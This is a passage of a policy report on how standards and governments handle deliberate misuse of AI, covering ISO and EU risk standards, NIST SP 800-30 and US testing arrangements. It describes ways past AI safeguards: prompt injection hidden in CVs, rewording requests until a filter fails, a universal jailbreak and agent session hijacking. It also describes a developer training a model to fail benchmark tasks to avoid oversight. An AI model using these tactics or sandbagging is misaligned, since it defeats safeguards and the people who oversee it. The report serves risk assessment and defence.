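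According to iTeh Standards' catalogue page *CEN/CLC/JTC 21/WG 2*, ISO/IEC 23894 is for organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI. It adapts ISO 31000, a general standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. A chatbot company could therefore follow the guidance by writing "criminals use our product for fraud" in its risk register and rating the likelihood as high and the damage to its reputation as moderate. The guidance also covers harm to individuals and society, so a careful company would add the victims' losses. But the company could still follow the guidance without describing how the fraud works or which steps the chatbot makes easier.

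ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter because an auditor can certify that a company meets it. The company must have a repeatable process for assessing AI risks and must assess how the intended use and foreseeable misuse of its systems could affect people. The auditor checks whether the process exists and whether the company follows it. The requirement doesn't specify which kinds of misuse to include, so a company could probably pass by considering only employees who trust a system too much.

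ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives more detailed advice on these assessments. Its focus on the people affected helps in estimating severity. In the fraud case, a company using it would ask whether elderly customers would lose more than others. The standard gives much less help in working out how many criminals would try the fraud, or what currently stops them.

### Article 9 of the AI Act

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks throughout a system's life. High-risk systems are mostly safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring or policing.

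The provider must identify and analyse the foreseeable risks of using the system for its intended purpose. It must also estimate and evaluate the risks that may arise from that use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Read literally, only the second duty covers misuse. This probably makes little practical difference, because a provider can't estimate a risk that it hasn't identified.

The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The reference to other systems goes further than the product-safety definition. It could cover a criminal who combines two individually harmless systems, the kind of combination that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had wanted NIST to address.

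The definition does not mention motive, so malicious use can qualify if the provider could reasonably have foreseen it. A provider can hardly claim that a method of misuse was unforeseeable after newspapers have described it, but it can argue that nobody expected a new type of attack, much as a Seoul signatory can.

Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information. This resembles the test of control in the definition of abnormal use for medical devices. The restriction shouldn't exclude malicious use in general. Although a provider might argue that it can't control a criminal's intentions, it can often control how much the system helps the criminal, for instance by checking identities or limiting bulk use.

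Article 9 does not require the provider to name an actor or trace the steps of an attack. The provider must estimate risk, which the Act defines as a combination of probability and severity, but it can do so in words rather than numbers.

### The European draft on risk management

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing standards that would turn these duties into procedures. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, decided not to develop the risk management standard with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context", according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The resulting draft, *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228), covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ISO/IEC 23894 is meant for managing the risks an organisation itself faces.

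The standard takes its definitions of "hazard" and "risk" from Guide 51 but changes the definition of "harm". The new definition adds interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property or the environment no longer counts on its own, but only if it can lead to injury or to interference with rights. A ransomware attack on a hospital would easily qualify because patients could die, while lost production at a factory would be harder to include.

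For misuse, the drafters used the AI Act's definition with small edits and added two notes, one that misuse "can be intentional or unintentional" and one that foreseeable behaviour includes that of "all types of relevant users". A user is any person who interacts with the system once it is in operation, so a criminal with an account is a user. But a provider could argue that criminals are not "relevant" users and that it does not have to consider them. The equivalent note in the Serbian glossary does not include the word "relevant".

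The draft has one clause on foreseeable misuse, another on identifying hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations, and an annex of examples. The definitions and clause headings are free to read, but the clauses themselves are in the paid version, which DIN, the German standards institute, sells from €173.40 (*AI Risk Management*, 2026). The free material shows that scenarios are part of the process, but not whether a scenario about deliberate misuse has to include an attacker.

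Under the draft, as under the EU Code, providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The criteria must be objective, but the draft doesn't specify acceptable levels. It defines "state of the art" as only generally accepted good practice, which is less ambitious than the Code's definition. Such practice can be a poor guide to misuse, because criminals may change their methods before a consensus forms.

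### The European draft on cybersecurity

The draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, from CEN-CENELEC's JTC 21, explicitly addresses malicious actors. It supports Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Under the draft, providers identify threats and vulnerabilities, then choose measures against attacks such as poisoned training data, deceptive inputs and model theft. The draft also has clauses on red-team testing and on assumptions about what an attacker knows.

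This is closer to a threat model than anything in the public parts of the risk management draft, but the target is the AI system. The drafters define cybersecurity risk as loss or disruption from an incident affecting that system. A criminal who uses a working system to harm someone else falls outside this definition unless he has to attack the system first. Getting past a model's refusals might count as such an attack, because the drafters define "direct prompt injection" as giving a system crafted instructions to influence its behaviour contrary to its intended use.

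A provider can include the cybersecurity threats it finds in its overall risk management process, and doesn't set up a separate risk management system for them. The risk management draft allows for this by stating that cyber threats can be hazards.

Suppose a company sells a system that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use under the Act. The two drafts would probably cover deliberate misuse of the system as follows:

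| Deliberate misuse | Risk management draft | Cybersecurity draft |
|---|---|---|
| An employer changes the settings to reject older applicants. | Covered, as foreseeable misuse that interferes with a fundamental right | Not covered, because the employer is an authorised user |
| An applicant hides instructions in a CV to get a higher ranking. | Covered if the provider sees the unfairness to other applicants as a harm | Covered, as indirect prompt injection |
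| A thief logs in with a stolen password and copies applicants' details for use in fraud. | Covered if the provider treats the theft as a cyber threat | Mostly not covered, because conventional IT security is outside its scope |

A provider could easily overlook the stolen password. Its security team might treat the theft as an ordinary IT problem, while the people writing the AI risk file might never ask what a fraudster could do with a ranked list of people who need work.

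### Deadlines and progress

Neither draft is finished. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, later extended to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with updates to October 2026. The delay was one reason for the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that postponed the rules. Article 9 will now apply to systems for sensitive uses from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

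The two drafts went out for comment in May 2026, and the German public could comment on the risk management draft until 11 November. The planned publication dates are 12 January 2027 for cybersecurity and 30 March 2027 for risk management. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, also lists an AI risk management checklist as under development. If the checklist included types of attacker, providers would find it harder to ignore them.

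CEN and CENELEC have completed one standard for the AI Act, on quality management, which they approved in June 2026 and published in October. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes the standard's aims. It gives companies no presumption of conformity until the European Commission has reviewed it against the Act and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

To save time, the standards bodies introduced a temporary measure that lets an AI standard skip the final vote if the comment stage ends with a positive result. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the drafters then leave any comments for the next version. If the risk management draft takes this route, an expert's 2026 complaint that it neglects attackers might not change the first edition.

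On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Greater openness would particularly help the standards address misuse, because criminologists and fraud investigators seldom sit on standards committees and can't correct drafts they haven't seen.

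### Why the most capable models fall under the Code

The standards JTC 21 is developing won't govern the most capable general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026 and directed their providers to the Code of Practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

A company can have duties under both sets of rules. If it builds a hiring system on its own general-purpose model, Article 9 applies to the hiring system, and the duties for general-purpose models apply to the underlying model. If a ransomware group gets help from the company's general chatbot, normally only the duties for general-purpose models would cover that misuse, because a general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system.

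### Whether one process can cover accidents and attackers

Using one process for accidents and attacks lets a provider see how its safeguards affect each other, for example when an emergency override that helps a nurse could also help a saboteur. It also avoids keeping two sets of records. Much deliberate misuse, such as the employer's discrimination against older applicants, is easy to predict without studying a cunning adversary. JTC 21 favoured this approach when it linked the cybersecurity draft to the provider's overall risk management.

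The difficulty is that attackers adapt to safeguards. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests. If 1,000 careless users each make one such request and then give up, 100 get an answer, so the filter prevents 90% of the harm. A criminal can reword his request after every refusal. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, his chance of getting at least one answer in n attempts is

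1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which is 65% after ten attempts and 88% after 20. A provider that recorded a 90% reduction in risk would be badly wrong about him. He may do even better if he learns from each refusal, or worse if the provider bans his account.

Adding safeguards can create similar false confidence. Two filters that each miss 1% of harmful requests would together miss only one in 10,000 if their errors were unrelated. But an attacker can search for a wording that both filters miss, perhaps in a rare language, and use it every time.

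A provider can deal with both problems within a general risk management process. It can estimate an attacker's chance of success over a whole campaign instead of a single request, and test its safeguards with a red team that is free to change tactics. To do this, it has to decide who the attacker is, what they know and how long they will keep trying. Information security standards such as ISO/IEC 27005 already distinguish deliberate threats from accidents, so a provider can analyze attackers separately without creating a separate risk management system.

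A single process is therefore justified only if it has specific requirements for hostile actors. The public parts of the European risk management draft allow providers to analyse attackers but don't require it. JTC 21 could fix this by amending the clause on risk scenarios to require providers to record, for each deliberate misuse, the attacker's goal, resources and likely response to each safeguard.

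## Cybersecurity risk assessment standards as a template

Cybersecurity specialists have assessed attackers for much longer than AI developers have. The U.S. AI Safety Institute drew on their experience when it suggested that developers use NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) alongside its own draft on misuse. The guide describes how an organisation can assess threats to its information systems. NIST wrote it mainly for federal agencies, but private companies can use it too. They can choose their own method, format and level of rigour, and can adapt the sample scales in the appendices.

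### How SP 800-30 rates an adversary

The assessor first identifies who might attack. NIST's sample list of adversaries includes lone individuals, insiders, groups, organisations and nation states. It also includes "customer", which suits AI misuse well because many people who misuse a model will have an ordinary account with its developer.

The assessor then rates each adversary on three characteristics, using five levels from very low to very high. Two of the levels look like this:

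| Characteristic | Low | Very high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Limited expertise, resources and opportunities | Very sophisticated expertise, ample resources and the ability to keep up several coordinated attacks |
| Intent | Wants sensitive information or disruption, and doesn't care about being detected | Wants to cripple or destroy a core function of the organisation from inside its systems |
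| Targeting | Looks for easy targets within a class of valuable organisations | Persistently pursues one organisation and studies its staff, suppliers and partners |

The assessor uses these ratings to estimate how likely the adversary is to start an attack within a set period, and how likely an attack is to do harm once it has started. The second estimate also depends on weaknesses in the target's defences. No formula turns the three characteristics into a likelihood, so the assessor relies on judgement and records the reasons. One sample table then combines the two estimates into an overall likelihood, and another combines that with impact to give a level of risk.

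Each level has a range of scores: 0–4 for very low, 5–20 for low, 21–79 for moderate, 80–95 for high and 96–100 for very high. "Moderate" covers more than half the scale.

### The ransomware group, rated twice

Suppose, using invented figures, that the ransomware group described earlier attacks 40 mid-sized firms a year without the model and succeeds against four of them (10%). With the model, it attacks 60 and succeeds against nine (15%). For simplicity, the success rate also serves as the score for how likely an attack is to do harm, although NIST warns that its likelihood scores are not true probabilities. The ratings cover the group's attacks on all such firms over one year.

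| Factor | Without the model | With the model | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Low | Moderate | The model makes up for some of the group's limited expertise. |
| Intent | Moderate | Moderate | The group still wants ransom money and still hides until it locks the data. |
| Targeting | Low | Low | It still looks for whichever firms are easiest to enter. |
| Likelihood of starting an attack | Very high | Very high | It was already almost certain to attack someone. |
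| Likelihood that an attack does harm | Low (10) | Low (15) | Both scores fall between 5 and 20. |
| Overall likelihood | Moderate | Moderate | The sample table gives this result for "very high" and "low". |
| Impact of one successful attack | High | High | The victim can't carry out its main work. |
| Risk | Moderate | Moderate | The sample table gives this result for "moderate" and "high". |

The number of victims more than doubles, but the risk is rated moderate both times. Only the capability rating changes, and neither of the tables that determine the result uses it directly.

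Intent, targeting and impact stay the same because the model doesn't affect what the group wants, how it picks victims or what one attack costs a firm. The two likelihood ratings stay the same because the scale is coarse. Twenty more attacks a year can't raise a rating that is already at the top, and a rise from 10% to 15% stays within the low band.

NIST's scale for accidents includes frequencies, such as one to ten times a year, but its scale for attacks does not. Using the accident scale for attacks wouldn't help here, because four and nine successful attacks a year would fall in the same band.

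Near a boundary, a small change in the success rate can change the risk rating. If 12 of the 60 attacks succeed, the success rate is 20%, which counts as low, and the risk is moderate. If 13 succeed, the rate is almost 22%, which counts as moderate, and the risk is high. It stays high even if all 60 succeed. If the assessor had rated the likelihood of starting an attack as "high" instead of "very high", the thirteenth success would not have changed the risk, because that row of the table gives the same result for low and moderate success.

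The table for overall likelihood is optional. NIST also allows an organisation to use the higher of the two likelihoods, the lower, only one of them, or a weighted average. Suppose the score for starting an attack is 98. Using the higher likelihood makes the risk high, using the lower makes it low, and using an equally weighted average makes it moderate. Under each of these three rules, the rating is the same with and without the model. NIST tells organisations to state which rule they used.

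The result also depends on whose risk the assessor is rating. For one firm among 10,000, the chance that this group attacks it in a given year rises from 0.4% to 0.6%. Both are very low, so the firm's risk from this group is low with or without the model. That rating is reasonable for the firm's security manager, but the developer has to consider all 10,000 firms.

SP 800-30 offers some remedies. An assessor can report scores instead of words, estimate how often a near-certain attack will happen, and record the cumulative loss from a risk that can occur more than once. For the ransomware group, these details would show the rise from four victims to nine, which is the most important result of the developer's assessment and would be missing from a report that said only "moderate".

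The U.S. AI Safety Institute also cited FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a quantitative method that estimates how often losses occur and how large they are. An increase in attacks shows up directly in a FAIR estimate.

### Other methods and catalogues

ISO (2022) describes ISO/IEC 27005 as guidance on managing information security risks for organisations that follow ISO/IEC 27001, its standard for security management. According to the American National Standards Institute, the 2022 edition introduced risk scenarios and contrasted two ways of identifying risks. In the event-based approach, as the certification company PECB explains, the assessor builds high-level strategic scenarios from the sources of risk and their effects on interested parties. In the asset-based approach, the assessor starts with something the organisation needs to protect, such as a customer database, and works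 out what could go wrong with it.

The event-based approach suits misuse better because a developer can start with a ransomware group and the firms it extorts, neither of which would appear in an inventory of the developer's own assets.

STRIDE is a checklist that Microsoft engineers devised in 1999. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying having done something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A designer asks whether an attacker could do any of these things to each part of a system. This might reveal that a thief could log in as another customer, or that hidden instructions could give an AI agent access it shouldn't have. But if a criminal uses his own account to get help with faulty code, the system has worked normally and none of the six categories applies.

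ATT&CK, a catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, gives developers, victims and police a shared vocabulary for describing attacks. It sorts attackers' observed behaviour into "tactics", which are their immediate goals, and "techniques", which are ways of achieving them. An analyst could describe the ransomware group's attack as phishing, the use of valid accounts, movement between machines through remote services, and encryption of data. ATT&CK also has an entry for attackers who obtain AI tools, but it doesn't list how often a technique succeeds or how much a particular model helps with it.

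ATLAS is MITRE's equivalent of ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems, such as poisoning training data, stealing a model or getting past its refusals. In a misuse case, these are often only the first steps. An analyst could use ATLAS to describe how the ransomware group got around a refusal, and ATT&CK to describe what it did next in the victim's network. Neither catalogue would be much help with a chemical attack, because most of the later steps happen outside a computer.

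### Recent adaptations to AI

NIST's main recent adaptation is for organisations defending themselves. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST now calls it the Cyber SI Profile. Its three focus areas, which NIST (2025) named Secure, Defend and Thwart, are protecting AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI.

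A firm worried about the ransomware group could use the third area to plan its defences. But the developer of the model the group uses needs to work out how much the model adds to the attack.

The closest adaptation for developers is still the cyber appendix to NIST's misuse draft, in which the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested multiplying existing harm by the model's estimated effects. In the ransomware example, the group makes 1.5 times as many attacks and each is 1.5 times as likely to succeed, so it has 2.25 times as many victims. The SP 800-30 ratings did not show this change.

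### What carries over to AI misuse

The Institute acknowledged that existing cyber frameworks mostly assess risks to an organisation, but thought developers could adapt them. Some parts need little adaptation.

The capability scale works for most actors if the developer adds the actors' skill with AI models and access to materials. The intent scale needs rewriting because it describes what an adversary wants to do to an organisation through its systems, which leaves no obvious place for someone who wants to poison a city's residents.

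A developer should also be careful with the SP 800-30 rule that lets an organisation drop an attack from consideration if it has identified no adversary capable of carrying it out. In AI misuse, this rule could exclude the cases in which a model makes the most difference, so a developer should rate each actor's capability with the model before dropping any attack. NIST also expects adversaries not to start attacks they know are beyond them, but a model could make them more confident.

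The concept of an attack chain applies well to AI misuse. NIST defines a threat scenario as a set of events, attributed to one or more sources and ordered in time, that results in harm. The EU Code's definition of a systemic risk scenario is less specific, as it includes neither a source nor an order of events. NIST also recommends analysing weaknesses together, because an attacker may be able to exploit some only after exploiting others. Similarly, a model's help with locking data is of little use to the ransomware group until the group controls the network.

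NIST uses the term "threat shifting" to describe how adversaries respond to safeguards by changing their timing, target, resources or method. Someone refused by a chatbot might wait for a new open-weight model, move to another provider, open more accounts, or split the request into harmless-looking parts. A developer that lists these responses is less likely to overrate a safeguard that only moves the problem elsewhere.

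SP 800-30 also allows an assessor to start from threats, from assets and possible impacts, or from weaknesses. Each starting point may leave some risks unnoticed, so NIST suggests repeating the assessment from a second one. Developers who follow the 2025 misuse draft could start again from the harms to catch any that their capability forecast missed.

The approach to documentation needs almost no change for AI misuse. Assessors record their assumptions, the reason for each rating and the rule for combining ratings. This helps other experts reach the same result from the same data, and helps the organisation compare assessments over time. NIST warns that without clear definitions and examples, experts relying on their own experience could produce significantly different results.

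### Where the template fails

In ordinary cybersecurity, an organisation can list the systems and data it needs to protect. An AI developer can do this for its own servers and model weights, which makes SP 800-30 a good guide to the risk of theft. But it can't list everything that a customer might use the model to attack. If a ransomware group uses the model, for example, the developer doesn't know the victims and has no record of their backups or old software. The developer can start from types of harm instead, but it will then know much less about the weaknesses that determine whether an attack succeeds.

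The lack of frequency data is a bigger problem for biological attacks than for ransomware. NIST lists historical data on successful and unsuccessful attacks among the inputs for estimating likelihood. For events with very uncertain likelihoods, NIST describes a range of approaches, from assuming that the event is certain to happen in the foreseeable future to assuming that an event nobody has observed is unlikely.

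For a biological attack with a very high impact and a low chance of success once started, the sample tables give a high risk if the developer rates the likelihood of an attempt as very high, but a low risk if it rates that likelihood as very low because there is no record of an attempt. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the developer's assumption about missing data determines the result.

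The third failure is that the organisation accepting a risk may not be the one that bears most of the loss. Under SP 800-30, an organisation compares its risks with its own tolerance and decides whether to accept, avoid, reduce, share or transfer them. A hospital that accepts a risk to its network will bear much of the loss if it is wrong, though its patients may suffer too. When an AI developer accepts the risk that criminals will use its model against hospitals, most of the loss falls on people who had no say in the decision.

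Control is also divided. The developer can refuse requests and ban accounts, but only the hospital can improve its backups, and only the police can arrest the group. A risk register with one owner for each risk would not show how much depends on the other parties.

### Whether developers should use it

The best argument for SP 800-30 is that developers have to rate likelihood and severity somehow, and a published scale is better than undefined words such as "moderate", which the EU Code allows. A company that used SP 800-30 would have to say separately how likely an attempt is and how likely it is to succeed, and give reasons for both, so a reviewer could challenge either judgement. This would be valuable even for biological weapons, where the reasons may be more informative than the rating.

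The guide also covers harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation, as well as threats directed "through organizations against other organizations". A criminal who uses a chatbot company's service to attack a hospital arguably fits this description. However, NIST defines a threat as acting through an information system, by means such as unauthorised access or denial of service, so the definition includes ransomware but not a pathogen released in a railway station.

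The most serious objection is that other people bear much of the risk, because a developer can't solve this by adapting the method. It can replace the five levels with numbers, rewrite the intent scale and start from harms instead of assets. But if it then compares the result with its own risk tolerance, it is still deciding how much risk other people should bear, and it earns money from the release. A careful assessment may make this harder to notice, because the final rating looks like a technical finding.

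For that reason, SP 800-30 is a better template for describing attackers than for deciding whether to release a model. A developer could use its actor ratings, scenarios and written reasons, but replace its final risk table with an estimate of how much the model changes the number and severity of attacks. Governments or regulators, who answer to the possible victims, would be better placed to decide how large a change is acceptable.

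## How governments share classified threat knowledge with developers

Governments have information about attackers that developers can't look up, much of it classified. Intelligence agencies track hostile groups and foreign weapons programmes, and weapons laboratories know which steps in building a bomb stop most people who try. A developer may badly underestimate an adversary for reasons that a government expert knows but isn't allowed to explain.

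Nuclear weapons are the clearest case because American law treats information about their design as classified from the moment anyone creates it. A company that wrote a detailed test of bomb-making knowledge could therefore create a classified document. In its 2024 safety report on the o1 model, OpenAI acknowledged that its nuclear tests used no classified information and that this limited what it could assess. It thought a full assessment would need the Department of Energy's help.

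The US government has several ways to help developers without giving them classified information. Britain has similar arrangements through UK AISI's work with national security officials.

| Channel | What the developer provides | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on threat profiles, which NIST's draft recommends seeking | A draft profile or a sensitive finding | Comments, if the agency can share any |
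| Nuclear tests by cleared staff | Access to the model | General scores and guidance |
| Jointly built tools | Engineers and a model to protect | Warning signs that uncleared staff can read |
| Testing agreements with CAISI | Early versions of models, often with weakened safeguards | Reports of flaws, with input from several agencies |
| The classified cyber benchmark | Access to the model before release | A decision on whether the model is "covered", and possibly the reasons |

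### Nuclear tests and a jointly built classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the American nuclear arsenal, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since 2024. According to Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4, NNSA gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance, and Anthropic doesn't publish the results.

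This arrangement protects the secrets well but adds little to a written threat profile. If NNSA reported that a model had become more helpful with one stage of weapons work, Anthropic could strengthen its safeguards there. But it would not learn whether most weapons programmes fail at that stage, which it would need to know to estimate the added risk.

In August 2025, Anthropic described a classifier it had built with NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. NNSA drew up a list of signs that distinguish weapons work from questions about nuclear power, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's technical staff read it. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier, then tested the classifier on several hundred artificial prompts. It caught 94.8% of the weapons-related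 prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

Real conversations were harder to classify. The classifier caught members of Anthropic's red team, who didn't know it was running, but it also flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. A further check, which summarised related conversations together, cleared the harmless ones. False alarms were likely after such a small test. If 100 of the test prompts were harmless, for example, a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless text would still have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of them. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 30,000 of every million harmless conversations.

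NNSA's list of warning signs let Anthropic act on part of a classified threat model without reading the rest. The list describes suspicious requests. It doesn't cover the people who make them or their chances of success, so Anthropic could use it to block misuse but not to estimate how much misuse to expect.

### CAISI's agreements and the TRAINS taskforce

CAISI, now CAISSI, is the main channel for most other risks. It announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers.

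NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, which lets testers measure what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals or stole its weights.

Experts from other agencies can join the tests, and they give feedback through a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). CAISI's predecessor set up the taskforce in November 2024 with members from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Tech Jack Solutions reported, citing a single source, that it had more than ten member agencies by May 2026.

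The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where experts can use secrets they can't share with a company to write test questions and judge the model's answers. The company gets findings that draw on the secrets but don't reveal them.

In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for the user. An attacker who combined these flaws with a method of hijacking the agent could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

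The same month, Anthropic reported that American and British government testers had found a "universal jailbreak", a way past its safeguards that worked for many kinds of request. The method disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of only patching the flaw.

These tests clearly made the products safer, but neither account shows that the testers used secret information about attackers. Skilled private testers might have found the same flaws. It is also hard to know how typical these results are, because the public mostly hears about the flaws that companies choose to describe, and companies have more reason to describe those they have fixed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about testing.

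### Executive Order 14409 and its cyber benchmark

Under these arrangements, the developer decides how dangerous its model is, with advice from the government. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives part of that decision to the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects sensitive government networks. President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking.

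The order gave the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting other officials.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it early to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer can also work with officials to choose these partners. The 30-day period may end well before the public can use the model.

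Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that Trump refused to sign an earlier version of the order, which would have allowed 90 days. David Sacks, a White House adviser, welcomed the change because companies could take part without delaying their releases. The shorter period may make the tests less reliable. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, the researcher Theo Bearman pointed out that outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them.

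Any threshold of this kind depends on a threat model, because officials have to decide which attacks matter and how much help from a model is too much. Suppose the NSA labels a model because the model can find flaws in the firewalls that government ministries use. The developer should then worry about foreign states and protect the model's weights from theft. If the NSA labels it because it can move through company networks, the ransomware group described earlier is a bigger concern, and account monitoring would help more.

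The label is the same in both cases. Agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may learn the reason, but the order does not entitle it to an explanation.

The order also created a clearinghouse for information about software flaws, which the White House launched on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE. Agencies and companies use it to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes. It could improve the part of a cyber threat model that covers existing defences, since a newly found flaw is less useful to criminals if most owners fix it within days. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit against four federal agencies, states that the White House did not name the companies taking part or the terms on which they joined.

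### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework for reviewing models by its 1 August deadline but didn't publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the benchmark and threshold, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

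Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft of the framework. On 4 August, officials presented it to more than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, Gao (2026) reported for Yicai. The officials didn't let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have had to rely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

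Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios, for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either condition. During a review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

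Open-weight models are exempt, though officials were considering whether to include them, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. One argument for the exemption is that the government can download an open model after release without the developer's cooperation. But attackers can download it at the same time and nobody can recall it, so early access would be more valuable for a dangerous open model than for a closed one.

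In late August, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…* (Conner, 2026).

### How voluntary the arrangement is

The order rules out using its section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence. Breaking Defense reports that Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote on X that a company can decline to join the programme but cannot refuse the label. The government has also shown that it can restrict models by other means.

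On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control rules against Anthropic. The company suspended worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within 90 minutes. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Between those dates, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without congressional approval. The think tank accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate, so its complaint is mainly about process. According to Gao, five Democratic senators made a similar complaint and asked the White House what standards it uses to evaluate models.

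As a result, a developer can no longer rely on its own threat model alone to determine whether it can release an AI model. It might conclude that its safeguards reduce the risk from criminals to an acceptable level, and officials might disagree. If the officials won't say which actor or attack worries them, the developer can't tell who is wrong.

### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. It sued them on 1 September and asked the court for a preliminary injunction to speed up the release, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The framework was still not public six weeks later.

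The group wants the text, the names of the participants, the legal authority for the programme, and the criteria for giving partners early access. It isn't asking for the classified benchmark or the threshold. Even if the group got everything it asked for, developers would still lack the information most relevant to their threat models, which is how much hacking ability worries the NSA and in whose hands.

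Publication would still help in other ways. Protect Democracy contrasts the framework with the response to the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Other companies could use those accounts to look for the same weaknesses in their own systems, but they can't find out whether the government's review tests for those weaknesses. That incident involved AI agents acting on their own, but the argument applies equally to new methods criminals use to misuse models.

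### Whether the secrecy is justified

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test tasks. Disclosing them could reveal which targets the NSA considers weak and which techniques it knows about. Developers could also train their models specifically for the test, and some would have a reason to aim for a lower score.

Suppose the benchmark has 200 tasks and a model is covered if it solves at least 120. A developer whose model solves 130 could avoid the label by training it to fail 11 of those, which would leave it almost as useful to a hacker.

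As with UK AISI's unpublished tests, these arguments for secrecy are weaker for the kind of attacker that the threshold assumes. The NSA could announce, for instance, that the threshold is meant to cover models that let ordinary criminals do what only states can do now. A developer could compare that statement with its own threat model but couldn't use it to cheat on the test. The framework consists mainly of procedures and conditions, which the order doesn't classify.

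Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. In the same hypothetical benchmark, a model that can solve such tasks 58% of the time would reach the threshold of 120 by chance about three times in ten. A developer that receives only the label can't tell whether its model barely crossed the threshold or solved nearly every task, and has no score to challenge.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, review the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. The paper also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

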